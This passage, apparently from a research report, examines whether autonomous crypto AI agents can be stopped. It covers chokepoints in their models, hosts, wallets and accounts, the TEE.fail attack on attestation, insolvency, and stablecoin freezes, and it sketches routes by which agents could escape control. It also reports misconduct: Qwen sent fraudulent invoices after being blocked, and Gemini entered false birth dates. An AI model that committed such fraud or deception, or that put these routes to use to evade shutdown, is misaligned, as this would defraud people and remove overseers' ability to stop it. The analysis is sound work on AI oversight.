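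The check still had gaps. Phala acknowledged that the operating system image was not yet fully reproducible, so an outsider who rebuilt it from source might not get the same hash. The makers also couldn't publish the configuration file, because it contained secret API keys (passwords for outside services). Phala instead offered a zero-knowledge proof, the technique Tornado Cash uses for withdrawals, to show that the hidden file had the right hash and named the published program. In the code Phala printed, the proof checks only one line and the hash of the whole file, so outsiders had to trust that the other lines did nothing improper, such as starting a second program.

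The language model ran outside the TEE, which was a bigger gap. The agent got its text from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models run by many companies, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to do this faithfully. Anyone at OpenRouter who altered the answers could have written the agent's posts without changing the attestation quote.

Phala also claimed that even an attacker with physical access to the machine could not tamper with the agent. A year later, on 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that undermines this claim. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's processors encrypt a TEE's memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The attacker fits a device between a memory module and its slot, records the encrypted traffic and works out secrets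 from the repetitions. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that these secrets can include the keys behind attestation, which let an attacker produce a valid quote for code that isn't running in a TEE. They also broke the protection of applications built on dstack.

The equipment costs under $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. A proper fix needs new hardware, but *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for it as unrealistic as of 2026.

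There is no sign that anyone attacked tee_hee_he like this. But the attack requires access to the machine, which the makers may have had, since they wrote that they could pull its plug. The proof was meant for people who didn't trust the makers, but it now convinces only those who trust whoever had the machine. Flashbots relies on such trust for its own products. When another attack on Intel's TEEs appeared, Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) concluded that its products were not directly affected, because they run at cloud companies it trusts not to attack them.

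### Who could have stopped it

The design took away the makers' power to impersonate the agent, but it left them and several others able to stop it.

| Supplier | Who could have cut it off | What would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter and the model behind it | OpenRouter, the company running the model, or the holder of the API key | Thinking, and with it new posts |
| Cock.li | The email provider | Nothing at first, but the agent could no longer have reset its X password |
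| X | X, and probably the holder of the developer account behind the access token | Posting |
| The machine | The makers, or anyone else in control of it | Everything |
| Intel's hardware | Intel, by no longer vouching for the processor | The proof, while the agent kept posting |

Without OpenRouter, the program would have kept running every half hour with nothing to post. The makers of an ordinary agent can switch it to another model in minutes, but nobody could edit this one. Unless its code already included a fallback, it would have stayed silent at least until the makers got the account back, so in this respect the lock made the agent easier to stop. The makers probably had a second off switch, since they supplied the API keys and whoever owned the OpenRouter account could presumably have cancelled its key.

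The agent could use its wallet to send and receive ether, but it apparently relied on its makers to pay for its model and machine. That puts it at Level 1 of Qu and colleagues' scale of self-sufficiency.

X could have suspended the account no matter who knew the password. Nous Research writes that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend", and by that standard tee_hee_he owned its wallet but not its X account. X did take down another agent that used TEEs, which was being developed by a project called Seers. In the forum thread *Seers X AI agent*, its developer didn't know why but guessed that a reference to a fictional character might have been the reason. An appeal would have been even harder for tee_hee_he, because no person could log in and any email from X would have gone to a mailbox that its makers couldn't open.

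The email provider, Cock.li, could in principle have taken over the agent's X account by requesting a new password and opening the reset message, since whoever runs a mail server can usually read the mail on it. The makers had considered running their own mail server inside the TEE, which would have removed this risk. They chose Cock.li because it allows accounts with no recovery option and because the password change was easy to automate.

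The most complete chokepoint was the single machine the agent ran on. The project's documentation, Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, lists this as a limitation, along with the reliance on OpenRouter. Recording an agent's identity on a blockchain does not remove the dependence on one machine. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent whose identity the Solana blockchain rechecks at every step, but acknowledges that the operator of a single host can still halt or seize the agent. That agent's main run lasted 2.36 days, and its host had to resume it twice.

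To keep posting, tee_hee_he needed OpenRouter, X and the machine, and had no substitute for any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each had an independent 5% chance of cutting the agent off during the seven days. Then

P(stop) = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

An equally strict backup for the model would have lowered this only to about 0.10, because there would still have been no substitute for X or the machine. Nobody seems to have tried to stop the agent. It was a harmless novelty that posted twice an hour, so the experiment is little evidence of how willing these suppliers would be to cut off an agent that did damage.

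### The end of the seven days

According to the project's documentation, a truly autonomous agent requires an irreversible transfer of control, but the makers made this transfer reversible. Seven days after launch, the agent's code was to print the account's credentials to a log that the human administrator could read. The administrator could then take the account back or pass it to another AI.

The timer was a sensible precaution. If the agent had begun posting threats, its makers could have shut it down, but that might have destroyed the only copy of the passwords and left only X in control of the account. With the timer, the makers would get the account back without weakening the proof in the meantime. It would not have stopped harm in the first week, when shutting the agent down was still the main remedy.

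The release also meant that from 5 November 2024 a person could have had the password, so the quote from 29 October could no longer show who was writing the posts. Nous Research mentions that the agent could instead sign each post with its wallet key, and followers could ignore unsigned posts. This would work even after someone else had the password, as long as the wallet key stayed in the TEE.

Neither Nous Research nor Teleport appears to have published what they did with the credentials. Somebody was still updating the project's code on 7 November, two days after the release was due, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. On 29 November, Nous Research released two more agents, GOD and S8N. In its release list, it calls them social agents and tee_hee_he an autonomous agent. It groups all three under "simulators", as part of a game that introduces AIs into society as peers. Nous Research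 also worked with Teleport on nousflash-agents, a modular codebase for building agents.

The design had more influence elsewhere. The creator of ai16z, a crypto project, shared the idea on the evening of the launch, and Spore.fun later ran its token-issuing agents on Phala's TEE cloud. Andrew Miller of Teleport later co-wrote the IC3 survey by Allen and colleagues, which treats unstoppable agents as a threat.

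## What deployed crypto agents actually run on

Developers have launched thousands of crypto agents since 2024, and some researchers describe them as already beyond anyone's control. Hu and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They write that such agents hold their own keys, run their own social media accounts and operate "free from human control". They define sovereignty as acting where no higher power can override one's decisions, and they warn that a flawed agent without a kill switch could do more harm. They put the total value of the agents' tokens at $10 billion by December 2024. Whether the agents escaped control depends on who supplies each one's model, machine, money and accounts, and whether any of those suppliers can intervene.

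### Truth Terminal and the man who approves its posts

Hu and colleagues date the phenomenon to 17 June 2024, when Truth Terminal appeared on X. They describe it as a chatbot that independently manages its X account and crypto wallet.

Its creator, Andy Ayrey, describes a more supervised arrangement in *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person* (2025), where he calls it "irresponsible" to let the AI be completely autonomous. If the model is about to post something truly horrible, such as a call to riot, he prompts it for more options and tries to pick the one that best represents the AI's intent. Ayrey feels obliged to let it post ("I can't cheat"), but he set that rule for himself and could drop it at any time. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* calls him the "human operator" and describes the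 bot's autonomy on X as limited.

Truth Terminal runs on a version of Llama that Ayrey trained further on about 500 megabytes of data. Llama is an open-weight model, so its developer, Meta, can't stop the agent by revoking an API key.

People also control the money. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. According to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, the bitcoin went into a dedicated wallet, and any withdrawal needed approval from both Ayrey and the Truth Terminal council. The wallet later held about $37.5 million, mostly, it seems, in tokens that crypto traders had created in tribute to the bot. The double approval stops Ayrey from emptying the wallet alone, but it also stops the bot from spending anything without human consent. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings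 of one such token privately, on condition that the buyers held them responsibly.

In 2025 Ayrey registered a non-profit, Truth Collective, to manage the bot's digital assets. The project aims to get official recognition that an AI can own property and pay taxes, according to *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human*. In the short term, the registration probably makes the bot easier to stop, because a court can send an order to a registered organisation but not to a wallet.

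Despite this fortune, other people pay for the bot. According to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey runs it through a lab called Upward Spiral Research, with money from two venture firms and a private backer. This puts Truth Terminal, like tee_hee_he, at Level 1 of the self-sufficiency scale that Qu and colleagues propose.

Hu and colleagues argue that supporters trust these agents because no human operator is there to manipulate them. But anyone who trusted Truth Terminal's posts for that reason and bought a token because of them was trusting Ayrey.

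### Spore.fun: breeding agents on one company's cloud

Spore.fun's agents are much closer to those Hu and colleagues have in mind. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, whose software also isolated tee_hee_he, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 as an experiment in evolution. Its agents must earn enough to support themselves and reproduce, or they die.

Each agent runs in Phala's TEE cloud. When it starts, it creates its own X login inside the TEE and issues a token through Pump.fun, a service for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain. It pays for its hosting from the token's proceeds. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may breed. Its code copies the agent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posts, then creates a wallet and launches a token for the child. An agent that doesn't reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, destroys itself,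 and its remaining money goes to a common treasury.

Phala advertises this as AI evolving without human intervention, but *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes how people who hold tokens vote on the characteristics of the next generation.

For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, about 94% of them replies, traced the tokens on Solana, and conducted two interviews with core developers. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. On 18 May 2025, only the original was still alive. Its token had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

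The second generation left three children per agent, the third 0.67 and the fourth 0.25. A lineage shrinks once this number stays below one. As far as the study shows, no supplier banned these agents. Demand for new tokens collapsed, and a rule killed the agents that were unsuccessful. The extinctions are therefore good evidence that agents can die for lack of income, but they provide little evidence of how well an agent would survive if a supplier refused to serve it.

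Part of the trouble came from snipers, automated buyers that monitored the wallets funding new launches and bought up the first tokens in the same block, leaving ordinary buyers with nothing. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", presumably meaning the first attempts at launching children, since the original agent survived. The developers responded with a patch that spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one with the fewest snipers. After ordinary buyers complained, the developers replaced the patch with a system that tried launches at random, abandoned suspicious ones and published a token's address only once the buying looked natural.

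Hu and Rong consider these patches crucial to the survival of later generations. The agents could not solve the problem themselves and lasted as long as they did because people outside the TEE kept rewriting the launch code. The TEE also prevented anyone from editing the agents' memory directly, but anyone with an X account could add to it by replying to them. The agents stored every reply and drew on it later, and hostile users repeated an insult until an agent began using it too.

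All the agents used the same language model, cloud, token service and social network (X), so any one of these suppliers could have disrupted all of them at once by refusing service. X alone had several ways to restrict them. It limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its programming interface, and since April 2025 has banned "inauthentic" accounts. Hu and Rong conclude that the agents' sovereignty is provisional as long as such companies can cut them off.

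The 2025 study also mentions a kill switch that lets the developers terminate any agent at will. *Sovereign Agents* later contradicts this, claiming that not even the deployer can unilaterally terminate a Spore.fun agent. The 2025 account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system, unless they have since removed the switch.

Nobody seems to have published a count of running agents since May 2025. Hu and Fangting, writing in August 2026, still describe Spore.fun in the present tense, but they rely on the 2025 study and give no new figures. At the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for running one system, the original agent's $114,072 would last about 13 years, although tokens with few buyers might sell for much less than their listed value.

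### ElizaOS and Virtuals

Most developers of crypto agents start from an existing framework. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examines the two largest, which create different dependencies.

ElizaOS, which Spore.fun also uses, is free software that a developer can run anywhere. It grew out of ai16z, a collectively run investment project that launched in October 2024 with its own trading agent. For each message, the software gathers information such as wallet balances and prices, and a language model of the developer's choice selects an action. The software then updates the agent's memory. Trading is an optional plugin, one of more than 90 kinds, so many ElizaOS agents may be unable to trade.

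This leaves the developer to choose most of what the agent depends on. An ElizaOS agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's machine doesn't need a model company or a cloud provider. One that uses a hosted model and posts on X depends on the model's host and on X, which has suspended ElizaOS's own account. The framework isn't a practical chokepoint, because anyone with a copy of the code can keep using it.

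Virtuals Protocol is a managed service on Base, a blockchain started by the exchange Coinbase. It provides a decision engine in which a planner gives tasks to specialised workers, and developers choose the plugins. Each agent has an NFT, a unique token that serves as its identity and has an attached wallet. Whoever owns the NFT controls the wallet. Each agent also has a token that buyers pay for in Virtuals' own currency, VIRTUAL, until the token is valuable enough to trade on an open exchange. Developers had launched over 17,000 agents this way by September 2025.

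An agent on Virtuals therefore depends on a supplier that an ElizaOS agent can do without. If Virtuals withdrew its engine, the agent would keep its wallet and token, but its developer would have to rebuild the part that makes decisions. Virtuals is also well placed to identify a harmful agent, because it hosts the tools, identities and market in one place.

### How many of them trade by themselves

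Yu and colleagues also tested whether agents that manage or advise on investments are as autonomous as their marketing suggests. Among over 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI, they found 1,035 that presented themselves as AI for investing in cryptocurrency markets. From these they chose ten prominent projects with different strategies, funding and degrees of openness. The ten are not a random sample, so proportions found among them may not hold for the rest.

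Only three of the ten, Axelrod, ai16z's Eliza and Alpha Arena, actively traded pooled money. Two placed money in interest-bearing schemes, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues could not establish whether the software or a person had initiated the trades for any of them. A blockchain records which key signed a transaction but not who decided on it. An agent that signs with a key in a TEE could prove its independence by attestation, as tee_hee_he tried to.

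The frameworks' teams were modest about what the agents could do. The ElizaOS team told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team described most agents on its platform as basic connections to outside services, with few capable of advanced execution. These were only two interviews, but the answers are more believable because both teams had an interest in making their agents sound capable. The answers also cast doubt on Hu and colleagues' description of ai16z as a venture fund fully managed by an agent. The interviews date from before the current generation of models, so they are better evidence about the first agents than about what an agent could do now.

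Yu and colleagues then measured the profits of 11 agent treasuries on Solana and of 925,323 wallets that had held the associated tokens. They compared each wallet's balance from one day to the next, counted increases as purchases and decreases as sales, and valued both at the day's median price.

| | Result at the end of February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Combined profit of the 11 treasuries | $34.3 million |
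| Combined loss of the token holders | $191.7 million |
| Wallets that lost money | 62.2% |
| Share of all gains that went to the top 1% of profitable wallets | 81.4% |

The holders' combined gains peaked at $2.4 billion according to one passage and $3.85 billion according to another. The tokens fell by an average of 93% from their highest prices.

Some of the $34.3 million in profit may be money that people moved out, because the method counts a transfer to another wallet as a sale. The figure therefore doesn't show that the agents could cover their own costs. Eliza's treasury was by far the largest, peaking at nearly $23 million, but it held only $138,957 on 30 November 2025. Axelrod's treasury never held more than $2,244, even though its token reached a total value of $22.7 million. At a dollar an hour, that $2,244 would keep an agent running for about 13 weeks. An agent like that probably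 depends on someone else to pay its bills, and that person can stop paying.

Agents that use different hosts and models can still lose their income at the same time if it depends on the same market enthusiasm. Most of the ElizaOS agents' tokens peaked within a few weeks of one another, around the turn of 2025, and then collapsed together. No regulator could reliably cause such a collapse, but it would leave many agents with less money to pay for a replacement if a supplier refused to serve them.

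### Half a million registrations

Public registers seem to be a simpler way to count agents. The ERC-8004 standard lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain, with a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its endpoints, the addresses where other software can reach it. The latest version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from 2026, counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains.

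Very few of these are working agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, checked the registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one live endpoint. Even these figures may overstate the number of autonomous agents, because a live endpoint can belong to an ordinary web service run by a person. On the other hand, the count leaves out agents that nobody registered or that have no public endpoint.

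The standard also lets users rate agents, but the ratings are an unreliable guide for suppliers deciding which agents to refuse. Xiong and colleagues found that 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base showed signs of being coordinated fake identities. Without the suspect reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left. A supplier that relied on the ratings could easily serve a harmful agent whose good reviews were bought, or cut off a harmless one whose rivals had paid for complaints.

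A registration can outlast its agent because the blockchain keeps the entry without any effort from whoever made it. Most of the half a million entries may never have had a running agent at all. The entries are therefore weak evidence that agents are hard to stop.

### A program nobody can change and an operator who can stop it

Suzuki built an agent on Solana whose rules no one can change. It is a research prototype on devnet, Solana's public test network, where the currency has no value. Its "brain" is a neural network with 416 weights, far fewer than a language model has. At each step, the operator's computer runs the network and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rules. A program on Solana checks the proof and records the agent's new state.

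The deployer of a Solana program normally keeps an upgrade authority, the power to replace its code. On 2 August 2026 Suzuki irreversibly set this authority to "none" for all the agent's current programs, so no one, including the deployer and the operator, could change the rules under which the agent advances.

This makes the programs as unchangeable as Tornado Cash's contracts, but the agent needs more than a working blockchain. The paper sets out four conditions for the agent to keep running.

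| Condition | What would break it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Solana keeps producing blocks | An outage or a reset of the test network | The network's validators and devnet's operator |
| The agent's account stays above 0.01 SOL, Solana's currency | The fixed charge for each step uses up the balance | The operator filled it, but anyone can add money |
| Someone computes a proof for each step and pays the network fee | The operator switches off the computer or stops paying | The operator |
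| A registered key signs the data the agent receives at each step | The key's holder refuses to sign or loses the key | The operator |

Suzuki tested the condition about money. In a run of 168 steps, the program took 10,000 lamports (billionths of a SOL) from the agent's account at each step, and the balance fell from 12 million to 10.32 million. The agent could have taken 32 more steps before reaching the floor of 10 million. When Suzuki drained a second, disposable agent's account below the floor, the program blocked it from advancing. But Suzuki acknowledges that a third party could keep a malicious agent going by topping up its account.

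Withholding the signature is a more reliable way to stop the agent. The program accepts only data signed by one key, which the operator registered at the start, and has no procedure for replacing that key. While the upgrade authority existed, the deployer could have added one. Making the rules unchangeable protected the agent from a hostile deployer, but it also means nobody can add a replacement procedure now, so losing the key would stop this agent for good. The operator could start another agent, but it would have a different identity and history.

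### Who can still step in

The agents differ a great deal in how much they depend on their makers.

| Agent | Model | Host | Wallet | Accounts and other services | People who can still intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | A retrained version of Llama | Ayrey's lab | People approve spending; a non-profit manages the assets | X | Ayrey, the non-profit, the backers, X |
| Spore.fun agents | One language model for all | Phala's TEE cloud | Keys in the TEE | X, Pump.fun | The developers with their kill switch, Phala, X |
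| Typical ElizaOS agent | The developer's choice | The developer's choice | Usually keys that the developer supplies | Whatever the plugins connect to, often X | The developer and any company behind the model, host or accounts |
| Typical Virtuals agent | A model working through Virtuals' decision engine | Virtuals or the developer | Attached to an NFT on Base | Virtuals' token market, often X | The developer, Virtuals, the owner of the NFT |
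| Suzuki's agent | A neural network with 416 weights | The operator's computer, with Solana checking each step | An account that only the program can debit | A key that signs incoming data | The operator, and devnet's operator by resetting the network |

Each agent in the table has someone who can stop it, so none is sovereign by Hu and colleagues' own definition. Their main example, Truth Terminal, fits the definition worst, because a person approves its posts and spending. Spore.fun is a better example. Once its agents' keys were inside the TEE, nobody could sign a payment in an agent's place. People could still shut down a harmful agent, but they could no longer take one over to recover stolen money.

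Hu and colleagues recognise that the model company can ban an agent, but they treat this as a weakness of agents on central clouds, one that open-weight models and decentralised computing could remove. Each part of that solution already exists in the table. Truth Terminal has a model whose maker cannot withdraw it, Spore.fun's agents have keys that nobody can read, and Suzuki's agent has rules that nobody can change. So far no agent in the table has all three, and an agent that did would still need to run on somebody's machine.

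The table is also biased toward agents that are well documented because their makers wanted attention. Most of these agents needed an audience to give their tokens value. A criminal who built an agent to run quietly would have no reason to use X, give interviews or register a non-profit. So the table can refute the claim that the famous agents have escaped control without ruling out that an obscure one has.

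People who can stop an agent may not choose to. Ayrey, Phala and Suzuki all wanted their agents to continue, and an agent's backers and token holders may lose money if it stops. Among the companies in the table, X has the least to lose by refusing to serve an agent. The others are useful as chokepoints because most of them have names and addresses, so a court or a regulator can put pressure on them even if they don't want to act.

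Suzuki describes how future versions could remove the operator's remaining control. An agent that earned and spent its own money would no longer depend on the person who funds it. If its key were kept in a TEE or split among several computers, the operator would no longer control the proofs, and a committee could replace the single key that signs its data. If the agent could also create children with keys derived from its own, it could fund and copy itself, and no single operator could halt it. Before anyone combines these features, Suzuki wants there to be a mechanism that lets a committee vote to pause an agent. The programs that Suzuki froze in August 2026 don't have one, and it is too late to add it.

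## OpenLife: six agents that had to pay their own costs

An agent can also stop because it runs out of money. Suppliers cut off any customer who doesn't pay, so they don't have to work out that the agent is harmful, or even that it is an agent. But this works only if the agent can't earn enough to pay its bills and nobody else pays them. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested this on six agents in *OpenLife*. They work on artificial life, a field that builds systems with some properties of living things, and wanted to see whether software could sustain itself on the open internet.

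### A budget in place of a metabolism

OpenLife runs on a modified version of OpenClaw, a free agent platform that wakes an agent on a schedule and when someone messages it. The language model keeps no memory between sessions, so at each waking the software gives it files that describe the agent's identity and how it should act. The agent can rewrite these files. A separate memory stores facts from the agent's experience and links them by meaning. Other programs check the agent's messages and wallet, suggest actions, and build tools it lacks.

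Each model call reduced the agent's budget, and a budget of zero counted as death. The agents had no assigned task. Five used hosted models: sami and uro ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the agent named "me" on GPT-5.4. The other, nyx, ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B on a local machine. The first agent, sami, started on 27 March 2026, and the paper covers about twelve weeks, until mid-June.

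### Forty days of money

The starting balance was $600. According to *$600 to Live*, a blog post the agent sami openlife wrote about itself, the money was supposed to last thirty days, after which sami would have to earn its own living or die.

At first sami spent most of its money on waking up. The software woke it every five minutes, and each time it read its diary, found nothing to do and went back to sleep. More than forty of these wakings cost 85 cents of its one-dollar daily budget, or about two cents each. The researchers then let sami set its own alarms. Sami's own account of this is not a very reliable source, but the paper also reports that waking and going back to sleep used most of the daily budget.

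After a week, sami had $499 of its initial $600 left and had earned nothing, according to *Week 1* by sami openlife. It had spent about $14 a day. At that rate, the money would have run out around 7 May.

The balance ran out before any of the agents earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers gave them a basic income of $15 a day. The paper doesn't specify whether each agent received $15 or they shared it, but sami's spending in its first week suggests $15 each.

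The first independent income came in June. Around day 79, sami collected its essays into a short book and put it on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. Sami had sold one copy in twelve weeks, while an agent that costs $15 a day to run would have to sell three every day to break even.

If an agent starts with a balance B, spends c a day and earns r a day, and c is larger than r, its money lasts for

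T = B / (c − r) days

With B = $600, c = $15 and no income, T is 40 days. Sami's $5 over 85 days, about six cents a day, would extend that by less than four hours. Earning $10 a day would extend it to 120 days, and at $15 a day the money would never run out. An agent that covers two-thirds of its costs therefore still runs out of money within months, but a small further improvement can keep it funded indefinitely.

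The experiment showed that these agents couldn't earn enough to cover their costs, and that an interesting agent may find a sponsor when its money runs out. It didn't show insolvency stopping an agent for good, because the researchers intervened.

### Why they couldn't earn

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons. The agents' own software wasn't yet good enough for sustained, self-directed work, and agents have almost no way to earn money on the internet. The software improved during the experiment, but the lack of ways to earn money remained a problem.

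Most websites assume that their users are people. The paper lists sign-up barriers, phone verification, unreliable logins and CAPTCHAs as obstacles. Sami had no bank account or identity document and couldn't register on freelance platforms under its own name. The researchers created the agents' accounts for them. They write that an agent cannot obtain an identity, a wallet or standing by itself. This is too strong for wallets, since any program can generate a cryptocurrency key. The difficulty is finding customers who will pay into the wallet.

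The agents also met resistance once they had accounts. Their mass posting attracted few readers, and someone dismissed it as "slop". Several ways of earning money were blocked, and one marketplace for small jobs was a scam. When the researchers mapped sami's memory after ten weeks, one of the main clusters was about failed attempts to make money.

One supplier, GitHub, cut sami off completely. On day 6 sami began looking there for bounties, which are payments for fixing other people's software, and submitted three changes to one project within 20 minutes. The project accepted one of them. GitHub banned the account the next day, and sami guessed this was because it behaved like a bot. Few cases show how an agent recovers from losing a supplier, and in this one people did the work. Within hours one of sami's human collaborators had set up a replacement code server and another had given it a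 machine rented from Amazon. These let sami keep storing and running code, but they couldn't replace GitHub's bounties or its audience.

People also repaired other failures and made software changes that the agents requested. The agents developed what they called an Escape Pod protocol, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move to another machine only after the group agrees that the agent's host is dead. This could help if a host refuses service, but not if an agent runs out of money, because somebody would have to pay for the new machine too.

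### How much the experiment can prove

OpenLife had no control group, and the researchers kept changing the software while it ran. The change that most complicates the results on earnings was to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. OpenClaw's default prompt told the agents "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". According to the paper, the researchers removed this clause in late April. If that is right for all six, the agents spent about a month under instructions not to acquire the resources they needed to survive, then had roughly two weeks before the basic income removed the pressure to earn. Sami's blog dates the change to its fifth day, so sami may have had longer.

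The researchers also controlled the agents' resources and could halt any agent. Under these conditions they saw no harmful escalation and no attempt to get around the containment, but they rightly don't treat this as a guarantee of safety.

Insolvency also meant something different for nyx because its model ran locally. No model company could cut it off for an unpaid bill, and its budget was presumably just an accounting rule. Running such a model can cost very little. A computer that draws 100 watts around the clock uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs 48 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaving aside the price of the computer, $600 would pay for more than three years of electricity, and one $5 book sale would pay for ten days.

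The hosted models were good for spring 2026, but better models have since come out, so a failure to earn money in May is weak evidence about what an agent could earn in December.

### What newer agents earned

Several companies have since given stronger models real money and told them to make more. These tests removed most of the identity barrier, because the organisers supplied the bank accounts, payment services and email addresses.

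Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a live iPhone app for 24 hours. The agent brought in no new revenue and lost $447. Only about $100 of that came out of its funds, so the rest was presumably the cost of model calls. The company then gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and 72 hours, and none earned anything from customers (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026).

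In early December, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, published results in *Make Me a Million-Bench* for 15 online businesses, five run by each of three models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, adds that each business started with $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and that the published losses leave out the cost of running the models.

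| Test | Length | Sales revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent | 24 hours | $0 | $447 |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | 72 hours | $0 | About $3,160, including $2,800 for model calls |
| Andon Labs, five Claude Fable 5.2 businesses | 77 hours | $698 | $1,013, without model calls |
| Andon Labs, five GPT-6.2 Astra businesses | 77 hours | $0 | $447, without model calls |
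| Andon Labs, five Gemini 4 Neon businesses | 77 hours | $128 | $1,282, without model calls |

The Claude businesses are a big advance on OpenLife. Each took in about $44 a day, nearly three times OpenLife's daily allowance, by selling things like permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. They lost money because each spent about $107 a day, much of it on advertising. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on their advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, close to the $1,710 the five businesses spent in total.

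That calculation ignores the cost of delivering the extra orders and, more importantly, the cost of the model. In the test with seven agents, model calls cost about $133 per agent per day. If the Claude businesses cost as much to run, they had about $2,100 in uncounted costs, more than their entire published loss. An agent that had to pay for its own model calls would probably use fewer of them, and three days is a short time to build a business. Still, none of these tests comes close to showing that an agent can cover all its costs.

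All 12 sales in the Andon Labs test came through Google's advertising service, so Google is another supplier that could bankrupt an agent by refusing to serve it.

The models also responded differently to identity checks in the tests. Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, according to Faisal, while Claude refused to enter a false one. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. A form that accepts whatever the user types therefore mostly keeps out agents that won't enter false information. A check that requires a document or a phone number is harder to get past, although a human accomplice can still supply either.

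Agents do better when someone else has already found the customers. Andon Labs also has agents run shops and cafés, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted people could do much better than the agent running an office vending machine. Petersson has an interest in that conclusion, and an office vending machine comes with a location and regular buyers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of a vending business, GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated year with an average of $15,515. The model's successor sold nothing in the real market, where it had to think up a business and find buyers.

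Agents can also sell services to other software, but that market is still tiny. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* counts 96,056 services with measured use, whose calls over 30 days were worth $74,931 at list price, an average of 78 cents per service. Even if agents had received all that money, it would have supported only 166 of them at $15 a day each. These figures are a rough guide to the size of the market, because the index leaves out what agents earn from people and list prices may differ from what agents received.

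Qu and colleagues point out that an agent needs only one narrow line of work that sometimes pays. The Claude results make this more plausible than it looked in May. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may find that illegal or abusive work pays better. In the test with seven agents, Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company Stripe would still deliver those emails. Bottleneck Labs halted the run and voided the invoices. Qwen was following an instruction to make as much money as possible, and nothing suggests that it was responding to a risk of running out of money. But an agent that has to cover its own costs has the same incentive, so relying on insolvency to stop agents could increase fraud before it reduces the number of agents.

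### Living off savings

An agent that starts with enough money doesn't have to earn any. The original Spore.fun agent's $114,072 would last about 21 years at OpenLife's cost of $15 a day. About $137,000 earning 4% a year would cover that cost indefinitely.

Money raised by issuing tokens is not a steady income, though, and it shrinks with the token's price if the agent doesn't sell. Yu and colleagues found that agents' tokens lost 93% of their value on average. After a fall that large, that wallet would have held about $8,000, enough for a year and a half, which is still a long time to wait for a harmful agent to run out of money.

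An agent can also make its money last by doing less. At two cents per waking, an agent that woke once a day would spend about $7 a year on model calls, plus the cost of its machine. It could do little harm in that state, but it could become active again if it received a donation or models got cheaper.

So insolvency is most useful against agents that have little money, are expensive to run and have no outside support. It would probably have stopped most of the OpenLife agents within weeks if the researchers had allowed it. It does little against an agent with a rich sponsor, a successful token or stolen funds, unless someone can stop the agent from spending the money it already has.

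## Stablecoin freezes by Tether and Circle

Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, can stop an agent from spending money it holds in those tokens. Weeks and Kharif (2026) report in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* that the two tokens make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation.

Agents need stablecoins to buy things because payments through the x402 standard are overwhelmingly made in them. With x402, a website replies to an agent's request with a price, the agent's wallet signs a payment, and the website delivers after checking the payment. Prices are usually in dollars, so a currency with a fluctuating value would be inconvenient for both sides. If the issuer freezes the agent's balance, the agent can still sign payments, but the token's contract will reject them. The agent then can't buy from any seller that accepts only that token, even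 though those sellers haven't refused to serve it.

### How a freeze works

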